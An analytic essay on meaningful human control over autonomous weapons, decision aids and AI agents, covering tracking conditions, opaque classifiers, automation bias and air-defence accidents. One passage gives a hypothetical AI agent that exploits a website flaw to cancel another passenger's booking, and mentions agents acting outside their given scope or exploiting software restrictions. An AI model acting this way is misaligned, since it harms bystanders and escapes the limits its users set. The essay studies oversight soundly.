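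The soldier may also name a class that differs from the one he has in mind. An armoured ambulance is an armoured vehicle, so a weapon that destroyed one would be following his order exactly, but he surely did not want that. A bulldozer, by contrast, is outside the class, and the weapon hits it by mistake. Wood says that the soldier intended to destroy tanks while knowing that civilians might die, and that the mistake therefore does not show a loss of control. But the soldier never intended to destroy the bulldozer and at most accepted the risk that it would be hit. His order explains why the weapon hit the tanks, but it does not show that he controlled the mistakes.

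### How the tracking condition follows from guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a person needs more than an order that the system carries out. The system must also respond to the reasons that matter, which they call the tracking condition. They derive it from guidance control, the control that Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires. Set out in steps, the derivation is as follows:

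1. A person has guidance control over an action only if the mechanism that leads to it responds to reasons.
2. Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered mechanisms inside one person's mind or brain, but some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that human decisions also depend on things outside the brain.
3. When a person acts by means of an autonomous system, we can therefore treat the system as part of the mechanism.
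4. The person then has the right kind of control only if the whole mechanism, machine included, responds to reasons.

They explain "respond" using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to track the facts. In their example, a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she is making coffee, it starts to rain and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees him serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is the new champion. The live match resumes and he wins. Her belief is true and well grounded, but she would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so she did not know it.

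The same test can apply to a weapon's sensors. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. The sensors track P if both of these are true:

- If children were present, the sensors would register them.
- If no children were present, the sensors would not register any.

The system must also adjust its response to who is present. It would have to hold back if children were at the target, but it might have to respond differently if the people there were young men carrying explosives, whom the law might allow soldiers to attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require the system to track both the facts and the human moral reasons that bear on them.

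A probabilistic system can satisfy the tracking condition, provided that someone sets a reasonable threshold of reliability for its purpose. Tracking is therefore similar to Shepherd's success rate, which measures how often the result matches a person's plan. But tracking also depends on whether the system responds to the relevant moral reasons, which the plan may have left out.

In 2018 they thought that autonomous weapons would fail the condition for two reasons. The first was that the weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires of the military personnel behind them about whether an attack is necessary, whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. In D-14, whether it is acceptable to strike a tank near a farmhouse depends partly on how much the army gains by destroying it, which the weapon cannot estimate. The second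 reason was that the weapons were not flexible enough to adjust to everything morally relevant in their surroundings. A weapon that could tell soldiers from civilians would still have to recognise civilians who had apparently joined the armed resistance.

Both reasons concern what machines could do in 2018, in surroundings that nobody had simplified for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that future weapons might pass. They also agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack in space or time. Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep control even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt only that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon.

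They even allow people to meet the condition by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on roads closed to them. Wood's advice to keep the anti-tank weapon away from building sites applies the same idea. The two sides are closer here than his criticism suggests, because limits set before release can help a weapon meet the tracking condition.

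### The thermostat and the sick colleague

Wood considers their theory a solid foundation but denies that control requires tracking. His counterexample is the thermostat that learns how warm he feels. One day he is wearing a thick sweater, so it lowers the temperature until the room feels like 72 degrees to him. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may become ill if the room is cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to keep the room warm, but the thermostat does not register it. If he can change the setting only early in the morning and forgets about his colleague then, he has neglected a moral obligation, but in his view the thermostat remained under his meaningful control throughout.

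Whether this refutes the tracking condition depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the thermostat alone, Wood is right, because the thermostat responds to no moral reasons and most people would still say he controls it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their condition to the people and the device together, and Kozlovski stresses that "system" in their theory covers the social setting as well as the technology. Wood and his thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's illness, because if he had remembered the visit that morning, he would have changed the setting and warmed the room. Guidance control requires a mechanism that can respond to reasons in a broad range of circumstances, but it doesn't have to respond every time. Wood and his thermostat may therefore meet the condition despite his ordinary lapse of memory.

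The example is less helpful to Wood if his colleague arranges the visit only at noon, when Wood can no longer change the setting. He then has a good reason to warm the room but cannot use the thermostat to do it. He still controls the thermostat in the sense that it is doing what he set it to do, for his own reasons, but he does not control whether it chills his colleague. The soldier is in the same position if he learns after release that a road crew has arrived in D-14, except that Wood can move his meeting to another room.

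The tracking condition is meant to ensure that a person controls what matters morally about a device's effects. The example shows only that a person can control a device that responds to no moral reasons.

Wood also objects that international law does not require weapons to track reasons or change their behaviour in response to new moral information, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions. This is a fair point about weapons, but under the law, the people who plan and carry out attacks are expected to respond to such information. A rifleman can do so until he pulls the trigger. With the weapon in D-14, people can no longer respond after release, perhaps an hour before the strike, and the weapon does not respond for them.

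### Whose reasons the system has to track

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but those reasons may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gives her a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon satisfies the condition, because it responds to her reasons and to the features of the surroundings that she cares about.

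Suppose two soldiers release identical weapons, with the same settings, over identical squares. Both want to destroy tanks, but only one cares about sparing farmers. The weapon serves the callous soldier's reasons almost perfectly but does not respond to the conscientious soldier's reason to spare farmers. It seems to follow that the callous soldier has meaningful human control and the conscientious one may not. This is a reasonable description of who gets what he wants, but it is useless for protecting farmers.

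The word "reason" has two meanings, which is part of the trouble. A motivating reason is a consideration that leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, even if nobody notices it. The danger to a bulldozer driver is a normative reason not to fire, even for a soldier who does not care about him. If a system has to track normative reasons, the callous soldier's weapon fails the tracking condition. This reading also fits the theory's origins. The agoraphobic in Fischer and Ravizza's account has a strong motive for staying indoors, but he lacks control because he cannot act on a good reason to go out. But the reading does not fit the example of the unlawful attack. Kozlovski lists the choice between the two kinds of reason among the questions that the tracking condition raises.

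A drawback of choosing normative reasons is that many of them are not specific to one person. If a strike would kill a farmer, the soldier, his commander and the engineer who designed the weapon all have the same reason against it. A weapon that responded to this reason would be behaving well, but we could not infer from its behaviour which of the three controlled it. For that we would need something else, such as the tracing condition, which requires that somebody properly understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

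According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a self-driving car should always follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes unwritten conventions too, but possibly not an individual driver's own interpretation of them. Kozlovski gives the example of a passenger who wants to be home for a football match and doesn't mind ignoring a stop sign that other drivers often overlook. The car should stop anyway. It may then be under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons of the people who made the rules, although the passenger could truthfully say that he is not controlling it.

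### Control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the kind of shortfall seen in the cold office a control gap. It is a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should possess or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The weapon in D-14 has causal control over which vehicle it destroys, but it cannot recognise moral reasons to spare one.

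They argue that these gaps expose other people to unacceptable risks of accidents and mistakes, and that people therefore have a duty to close the gaps, at least far enough to make the risks acceptable. They suggest four methods: turning the artificial agent into a moral agent, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control.

The idea of a control gap helps explain why thermostats seem harmless. In an office full of healthy people, the timing of the boiler needs hardly any moral judgement, so it does not matter that the thermostat has none. When somebody arrives who may become ill in the cold, a gap opens even though nobody has altered the device. The size of the gap depends on what a selection can do to people as well as on the machine that makes it. Wood's limits on place and time can be described as narrowing the gap, because they restrict a weapon to places and times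 where its selections need little moral judgement.

According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, philosophers typically regard autonomous machines as *minimal agents*, which have states such as beliefs, desires or intentions and can reason, decide and act on their own, but lack moral control. Wood would reject some of this vocabulary, since he denies that machines decide anything. He could still accept that there is a gap, because the mismatch arises even if the weapon has no mind, as long as its software determines which vehicle explodes and nobody capable of moral judgement does.

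This approach also separates control from blame, which earlier writers often discussed together. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly divides the notion of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### When a trained classifier settles what counts as a tank

The soldier can order a strike on a class of vehicles, such as tanks, only if the weapon can recognise that class from its sensor readings. In a simple weapon, an engineer writes the rule for this, such as attacking anything above a certain size with an engine above a certain loudness. Other weapons use a learned classifier. Engineers supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure finds a rule that separates tanks from everything else. Nobody chose the features this rule relies on or their weights, and the engineers may be unable to identify them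 by inspecting the finished model, in which case the model is called opaque.

A classifier can pass its tests using the wrong rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures correctly. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures but not the husky pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. They also mention an alleged case in which a program learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the clouds in the sky.

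Something similar could happen in D-14. If engineers photographed tanks on a muddy training ground and bulldozers on dry building sites, the classifier might learn to detect mud. It would do very well on more photographs from the same places but mistake nearly every bulldozer in a muddy field for a tank, even with a higher confidence threshold.

By Shepherd's measure, the soldier would then lose much of his control. Like a dog handler, he knows how well the classifier has performed in the past but not what rule it follows, so he might not predict the failure.

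Wood thinks users can still control a weapon that relies on opaque AI for some processes, because they can make it far more predictable by choosing narrow targeting parameters. How much this helps depends on what the opaque part is allowed to do. If engineers use an opaque classifier only to block attacks that other sensors would have permitted, its odd mistakes will let some tanks escape but will not add bulldozers to the targets. If the classifier's approval is enough to start an attack, the same mistakes will kill people. Even when the classifier can only block attacks, a commander may send the weapon into an area full of bulldozers because he trusts the classifier to spare them, and human control then depends on the opaque part again.

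It also matters whether anyone can check the result. People largely agree on what a tank is, and can inspect a wreck to see whether it was one. They cannot check labels like "hostile person" or "high-risk traveller" in this way. If border guards turn a traveller back, they never find out what he would have done. A classifier that applies such a label partly determines what the label means, on grounds that no human chose and that may be impossible to review. A soldier who ordered a strike on every hostile person in D-14 would largely leave it to the classifier to define the class he appeared to name.

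### Intermediate aims and whether AI agents are tools

Systems also choose how to reach a goal. A guided missile adjusts its path as its target moves, and a navigation system picks the roads. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a task in ordinary words, breaks it into steps and carries them out using other software. It chooses much more than a missile or navigation system does, because the user may state only the final goal and leave the agent to set the intermediate ones.

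A user seems to have a high degree of control by Shepherd's measure if the agent usually delivers what she asks for. But Shepherd also requires success to come about in the normal way. Suppose a secretary asks an agent to get her employer onto a full flight, and the agent uses a flaw in the airline's website to cancel another passenger's booking. The secretary has the seat she wanted, but she did not control how the agent got it, and the other passenger lost a seat because of a step she never considered.

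The agent also complicates the idea of a use plan. The plan for a kettle consists of steps the user takes, and she can learn all of them. With an AI agent, she supplies the goal and the agent produces most of the steps. She is a little like a manager giving an assignment to a new employee, except that she cannot assume the agent shares the employee's sense of what is off limits.

Writers disagree about whether such a system is still a tool. Wood assumes that existing AI systems, and those likely in the near future, are not properly agents. He acknowledges that computer scientists use the term differently, but does not argue against their usage at length. A leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study and construction of agents that do the right thing, where people supply the objective that determines what is right.

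Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that semi-autonomous machines, such as sophisticated drones, can act independently in some situations but cannot set their own goals, and are not even minimal agents. An AI agent that chooses its own intermediate goals falls between their categories, because a human still sets its final goal.

By Wood's own standards, an AI agent can be a tool that its user does not control. Even if Wood is right that the secretary's agent merely turns input into output, she did not choose the step that harmed the other passenger, and she may have had no way to foresee it. That falls short of the competence Wood requires of users. He also thinks that programs should not be open-ended, but people often give AI agents open-ended tasks.

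The user can try to narrow the outcomes by restricting which accounts, programs and websites the agent may use, and how much money it may spend. These restrictions serve the same purpose as the map square and the time limit in D-14, but they may be less dependable than a physical limit such as a weapon's range. A restriction on a computer network is often itself software, which may contain flaws that an agent can exploit while pursuing its goal. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on agents that had acted outside the scope people had given them.

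### Learning in use and models fixed before release

Some systems keep changing their own rules while people use them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such learning machines are a problem for our usual ideas of responsibility. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do later, because its behavior depends on what it learns after it leaves the factory. Matthias concluded that the maker and operator lack the control that would make it fair to blame them, which would leave a responsibility gap.

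A commander who knowingly releases a learning weapon can plausibly be held responsible for deciding to rely on it, like a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The case for holding the commander responsible for the results is weaker. The person tossing the coin has decided beforehand what each of the two possible outcomes will mean, but nobody can list in advance everything that a learning weapon may come to treat as a target.

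Wood avoids the problem by excluding such systems, because his argument requires ultimate human control over the program. He later says these systems probably should not be deployed at all.

This exclusion may rule out his own counterexample. If the thermostat learns from him in his office, it learns in use, and his argument does not cover it. He could repair the example by supposing that the manufacturer finished training the thermostat before selling it. The colleague would be just as cold, so the objection to tracking would be no weaker.

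Wood may also control the thermostat that learns in his office. If it can only move the temperature between 60 and 80 degrees, nothing it learns will take the room outside that range. This suggests that people can keep control of a system that learns in use when it has firm limits and little is at stake. A weapon that can change its own criteria for a target has no comparable limit on its most important selection, which is whom or what to attack.

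The exclusion does not cover an opaque model that stops learning before release. Such a model has one important advantage, which is that the model people test is the model they use. Suppose that engineers show it 300 bulldozers and it takes none of them for a tank. If it misidentified 1 per cent of bulldozers, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The engineers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, even if they do not know how the model works. If the model keeps learning in the field, this result applies to an earlier version that may have behaved quite differently.

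But the calculation assumes that the 300 bulldozers are a random sample of those that the weapon will meet. The classifier that detects mud has not changed since its tests, yet its error rate rises sharply in the wet fields of D-14. To the soldier, this would look much like the failure of a learning system, because a weapon with a good record has begun to hit bulldozers and he cannot tell why. With a fixed model, though, he can find out where and when the tests took place and use the weapon only in similar conditions. This precaution helps less with a learning model, which may start to behave differently even where engineers tested it.

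The line between fixed and learning systems is also blurry. If an army retrains a model every month on data from its latest missions, each update produces a new model that needs new tests. An army that skips those tests is letting the weapon learn gradually in use. Many AI agents run on a model whose internal settings no longer change, but they keep notes as they work and use them to guide later steps, so an agent may come to follow a rule it did not have when it started.

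An agent of this kind counts as fixed if the test is whether the model's internal settings change. Wood's reason for his exclusion supports a stricter test, which is whether the program still follows the rules people examined. If it doesn't, they no longer have ultimate control over it in any useful sense. An opaque classifier can pass this test if nobody has altered it since its trials and the soldier uses it in similar conditions, but an agent that has rewritten its own instructions cannot, even if the underlying model's settings have not changed.

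## Whether the person is still deciding

Wood thinks a person using a decision aid may have less control than the soldier who sends a weapon into D-14 and cannot call it back. A decision aid is software that works through information and recommends something, such as a target or a diagnosis, which a person then accepts or rejects. One would expect this person to have more control, because she stays in the loop for every decision, while a weapon that makes its own selections leaves humans out once they have released it.

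### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if a competent user decides what to do and uses the system to carry it out, and *will-offloading* if the user hands that decision over to the system. His main example of offloading is decision aids for intelligence analysts, which armies develop because they now collect far more data than their staff can read.

An analyst might approve every strike her software proposes, one every few minutes, because she assumes it has more information than she does. No weapon fires without her approval, but Wood denies that she meaningfully controls anything. He says people in her position have become "minotaur". In writing on human-machine teams, a minotaur is a team in which the machine directs the human, the reverse of a centaur.

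Roff and Moyes had already said that pressing a button when a computer prompts you is not control. Wood explains how a competent person ends up doing it. The software's recommendation reaches the analyst before she has formed a view, so she asks whether anything is wrong with calling the object a tank instead of asking what is in the field. She then tends to notice what fits the recommendation. She also believes that the software has considered more information than she could, which makes disagreement hard to justify, even to herself. After a run of good recommendations, she trusts it over her own judgement.

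Psychologists call this over-reliance *automation bias*. It causes errors of commission, when someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no alarm sounded. The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, where people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

In the invented figures for D-14, an analyst who approves targets could do worse than a soldier who releases a weapon and leaves. By day, six bulldozers are wrongly proposed as tanks. A careful analyst could reduce the expected number hit to 0.3, but if the analyst has stopped looking closely and rejects only 10 per cent of the wrong proposals, the expected number is 5.4. A soldier who waits until night and leaves the weapon unwatched can expect it to hit 0.6, so the analyst must reject 90 per cent of the wrong proposals to match him.

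This comparison favours Wood because the two people work at different hours. If the analyst also worked at night, even her careless checking would reduce the expected number from 0.6 to 0.54. Her approval becomes dangerous when it persuades a commander that he can safely send the weapon out by day.

### Whether the distinction sorts systems or uses

One objection to Wood's contrast is that a commander who sets the parameters of a decision aid and orders his analysts to act on its recommendations seems to be doing much the same as one who sets the parameters of an autonomous weapon. Wood replies that the two cases differ in kind. The user of the weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, including who else may be nearby, because he knows he cannot correct anything later. With a decision aid, the software produces the choice and people become involved only afterwards.

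The reply fits the analyst better than it fits her commander. If the analysts approve nearly everything, the software, the analysts and the weapon together behave like an off-the-loop system, and the commander who set the parameters is in the same position as the soldier in D-14. He could have as much control as the soldier if he set the limits as carefully. But he has less reason to be careful, because he expects the analysts to catch mistakes, while they may assume that he and the software already have. A soldier who releases a weapon he cannot recall cannot expect anyone to check it later. This difference in incentives is a matter of degree.

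The soldier can offload his decision too. Suppose a program studies a month of drone footage and recommends square D-14, a mission between midnight and four, and a confidence threshold, and he accepts all of this at a glance. Wood's steps towards offloading have then happened before the release. The weapon still carries out the soldier's order, but he hardly decided what to order. But if an analyst studies the footage, concludes that the object is a tank and only then opens the recommendation, she is using a decision aid to support her own judgement.

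The distinction is therefore better for classifying uses of a system than for classifying systems. Wood nearly accepts this, since he allows that design and training affect whether a decision aid makes someone a better judge or a cog, and he calls his account a brief first look. To apply his account, an assessor has to watch people using the system and ask how the commander arrived at the limits.

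### When deferring is reasonable

Some philosophers think that people should sometimes defer to machines. Wood cites Fritz (2024) for a defence of deference to highly reliable decision aids. Simple arithmetic shows the attraction of such a view. Suppose the software classifies 95 per cent of vehicles correctly and the analyst 80 per cent, that each must answer "tank" or "not a tank", and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

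software right, analyst wrong = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

analyst right, software wrong = 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The analyst and the software disagree about 23 vehicles in every 100, and the software is right about 19 of these. An analyst who always insists on her own view makes the results worse, and if she knows these figures, she has a good reason to defer.

She may even keep some control by following a well-tested program. She has chosen her method, as a person who tosses a coin has, and hers is much better. But she chose it only once, when she adopted the rule. Her later approvals add nothing, and her superiors should not count them as a safeguard.

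Complete deference also wastes what she knows. In the example, she would have been right about four of the five vehicles that the software got wrong. If the army sent another drone for a closer look whenever she and the software disagreed, it could catch most of these errors by re-examining 23 vehicles in 100. The software's reliability also depends on the question. A program with an excellent record of recognising tanks may have no record of judging whether destroying a tank beside a school is worth the risk to the pupils.

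### What air defence accidents show

Air defence crews have worked with automated identification and targeting for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems and studied the operators' role in the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and in cases where American-made Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft.

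Bode and Watts conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They call the remaining role minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator has little to do while the system works normally, but when it goes wrong she has very little time to understand a situation she has not been handling herself.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit this description well. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute two of them, in which three people died, partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe. The crews' organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings, so the crews did little to challenge the machine's mistake.

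The case of Iran Air 655 supports the opposite conclusion. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. In that case, deferring to the system would have saved the passengers.

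The accidents therefore do not support a general rule of trusting machines less. They also cannot show how often crews catch an error in time, because a set of disasters leaves out those cases. But they do weaken Wood's use of anti-missile defences as a plainly acceptable example. Bode and Watts think that people have too readily accepted air defence by assuming that its controlled settings amount to meaningful human control. Their criticism is strongest for systems such as the Patriot, which can fire at aircraft as well as missiles. It is weaker for batteries that engage only incoming rockets, which are less likely to endanger an airliner.

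At least 89 militaries operate air defence systems, and Bode and Watts argue that this daily practice has quietly set a standard for how small the human role may be, whatever diplomats are discussing in Geneva. They would require three things of an operator, besides the ability to abort:

- a working understanding of how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses
- enough understanding of the situation
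- the capacity to scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it

Wood would agree with Bode and Watts that a passive supervisor controls little. Bode and Watts think the decisive control is at the point of use, so the operator needs a real role there. Wood would instead place it earlier, in the limits set before release.

### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to test how people respond to advice from software. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. After answering, the participant usually received a recommendation, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still being tested.

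Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials in which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

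Changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, because about half of the recommendations were correct. The participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, which is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing is unlikely to do worse by taking advice.

Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often. (The rates are 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text.) The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested. According to the text, they switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, whereas the young civilians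 switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than comparable civilians, and suggest that military education may be the reason. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had more reason to keep their first answers. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, and they were not under fire.

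The most important feature of both experiments for Wood's argument is that every participant answered before seeing the recommendation. The framing effect Wood describes starts with the recommendation, so the experiments did not measure it. They do suggest that people who commit to an answer first can resist a recommendation that contradicts it. About half of the recommendations contradicted the participant's answer, so even if every change in the larger survey followed a contradiction, people changed their answers in less than half of those cases.

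Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a program makes ten errors in 100 cases and its operator catches eight, so two get through. Engineers then reduce the program's errors to two, but the operator, who now hardly ever sees one, catches only 10 per cent. On average, 1.8 errors still get through, so the people the program might harm are barely safer, even though it makes 80 per cent fewer errors.

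### How long a driver needs to take over

Many partly automated cars steer and brake while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. By Frankfurt's test, she guides the car only as long as she is prepared and able to intervene. One estimate is that a driver needs 8 to 15 seconds on average to understand the situation again after a signal to take over. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 240 metres in 8 seconds and 460 metres in 15.

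After the signal to take over, a driver may put her hands on the wheel before she knows which way to turn it. A manufacturer that measures only how quickly drivers touch the wheel will overestimate their control. The time a driver needs also depends on what she was doing before the signal, and the average is too short for slower drivers.

Sometimes there is no signal, because software cannot warn anyone about a hazard it has not recognised. The political theorist Elke Schwarz discusses one such fatal crash, from 2016, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. A Tesla failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry's trailer from the bright sky. The driver was relying on the car's autonomous features, had become distracted and did not brake. By Frankfurt's test, he was not guiding the car, whether or not he was legally responsible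 for the crash.

A driver who takes eight seconds to respond cannot help a car that needs help within two. The car's designers can either keep her attention on the road throughout the drive or restrict the car to roads where it can stop safely without her. The second solution sets a limit before release, like the soldier's map square.

### Schwarz's argument about moral judgement

Schwarz has a deeper objection to treating such systems as tools. She accepts that an operator can control a rifle or a tank and answer for its use. But she thinks an AI-enabled weapon is better understood as a network of sensors, software and people, in which the operator is one element among many. The network shapes what the operator sees, how much time she has and which options she considers, so it also shapes the purposes it is supposed to serve.

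She describes three limits on the operator's judgement, the first of which is cognitive. Drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, she distinguishes slow, deliberative reasoning from the fast, automatic kind that people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they push doubt aside, fit fragments of evidence into a familiar story and ignore what is missing. They are especially likely to reason this way when using computers.

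The second limit is the operator's knowledge. If a human commander orders an unjust strike, the operator probably knows something about his background and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge him. She has no such knowledge of an opaque program. Training and experience might help, but engineers keep updating the software, so her understanding of it may go out of date. The third limit is time. Some ship defences complete an engagement within seconds, and faster software leaves even less time for moral thought.

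Schwarz fears that people who work under these conditions will lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing, which she calls a "de-skilling of moral faculties". Armies that adopt the technology to reduce morally risky decisions may end up with soldiers who are worse at making them. She had gone further in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's position, where she wrote that moral agency "inevitably atrophies".

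The danger is plausible, since people lose other skills they stop practising, but "inevitably" is too strong. Establishing the claim would take a study that follows operators over several years and measures their moral judgement, and Schwarz does not offer one. She also says that interaction with AI systems produces outcomes "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". The *Vincennes* crew is a counterexample, as are the many participants who kept their answers when the algorithm contradicted them.

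Her argument is still a problem for Wood as well as for defenders of human approval. His soldier needs good judgement to set the limits for D-14, including a sense of which mistakes would be intolerable. If he spends his career releasing weapons without ever looking at a particular vehicle or meeting the people near it, it is hard to see how he would develop that sense. Wood can reply that planning a mission is itself practice in moral judgement. This seems right if the soldier studies the results afterwards, but doubtful if he only receives a count of vehicles destroyed.

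### Designing systems that operators can contest

One response is to change the systems so that operators have to use their judgement. In 2025 Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed designing systems so that operators can contest the outputs. Wood mentions their work as a possible answer to the framing effect.

An operator needs a reason to doubt a recommendation before she can sensibly contest it. Philosophers distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting* reason is evidence that the conclusion is false, such as a scout's report that the supposed tank has a bulldozer's blade. An *undercutting* reason shows that the grounds for the conclusion are unreliable in this case, as when the operator learns that the classifier mistakes mud for tanks and that it has rained all week. A screen that shows only "tank, 94 per cent" gives her neither kind of reason. She would need to see which sensors support the identification,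 the conditions under which engineers tested the software, and a view of the object that the software has not interpreted. She would also need the authority to hold the strike while someone investigates.

Kahn and colleagues report research suggesting that the best remedies for automation bias make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust. The timing of the software's answer may matter more than the explanation. If an analyst has to record her own identification before she sees the answer, she cannot merely approve it, and she practises the judgement that Schwarz fears she will lose.

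Such designs help less when time is short. An operator with three seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot use a right to contest, however good the screen is. It would be more honest to treat her as off the loop and judge the system by the limits people set beforehand.

Targeting is often less urgent than missile defence, and in those cases much of the hurry is a choice. Kahn and colleagues report that with the Maven Smart System, a decision aid for targeting, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army that saves that much labour could use some of it for checking.

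### Signs that approval has become a formality

**Time per decision** is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose an analyst approves 200 targets in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check of the footage takes ten minutes. She could have checked at most 48 of them, so she approved at least 152 without a full check. An assessor who knows how long a check takes can therefore use short times to show that one did not take place. Long times are only weak evidence that she did the check, since she may have been waiting for a radio channel or taking a break.

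Timing operators' decisions can also direct attention to the wrong person. Early reports about Lavender, a decision aid that the Israeli military used in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, an assessor who timed the operators would have missed the more important decision about where to set the confidence threshold.

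**The rate of disagreement** means little until the assessor compares it with the software's error rate. If an analyst accepts all of 500 recommendations and good tests suggest that 4 per cent are wrong, she has probably let about 20 errors through. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, accepting all 500 may be right. A high rejection rate does not prove good judgement either, because she may be rejecting correct advice, as the *Vincennes* crew did. If her superiors set a target for rejections, she can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

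A more informative measure is how often the analyst approves correct recommendations and how often she approves wrong ones. An analyst who approves 98 per cent of both adds nothing to the software, whereas one who approves 95 per cent of the correct recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones is a real check. Trainers can obtain these figures by planting errors in exercises. But people may be more alert in an exercise than at the end of a night shift, and planted errors are usually ones that somebody has already thought of. Testing whether she can spot a bulldozer mistaken for a tank also does not show whether she would refuse to strike a real tank when the strike would be wrong.

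Access to independent information determines whether the operator could disagree with the software for a good reason. If she sees only an image that the software has selected, cropped and labelled, she will tend to repeat the software's errors. A second drone or a scout on the ground gives her something to compare it with. The assessor can establish from the equipment and the logs that she had such a source and opened it, but not that she thought about what she saw. Asking her to explain a few past approvals, using only what she knew at the time, would help, although people are good at inventing reasons afterwards.

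The assessor should also find out what happens after a refusal. If the strike goes ahead anyway, or the analyst has to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, the procedure pushes her to agree, however much time and information she has. A rule that treats approvals and refusals alike removes that pressure but cannot make her pay attention. If an army has no records on any of these points, its commanders should set the limits on place, time and targets as if nobody were going to check the recommendations.

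## Who answers for the outcome

A farmer who lives near D-14 and an investigator who arrives after a strike might both ask whether a human controlled the weapon, but an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other. The farmer wants to know whether the weapon is likely to kill him, while the investigator wants to know whom to question and perhaps whom to charge.

### What a finding of control is for

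The three human roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe correspond to three separately argued purposes of control: preventing harm, making someone answer for it, and keeping grave decisions with moral agents.

The argument about harm is that people and machines make different mistakes. Image-recognition programs mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool them. An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes overall than soldiers and still make some that a soldier would notice at once.

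The argument about accountability comes from international criminal law, which punishes individuals and generally requires that they acted with intent or knowledge. If nobody had the relevant knowledge, a court cannot convict anyone.

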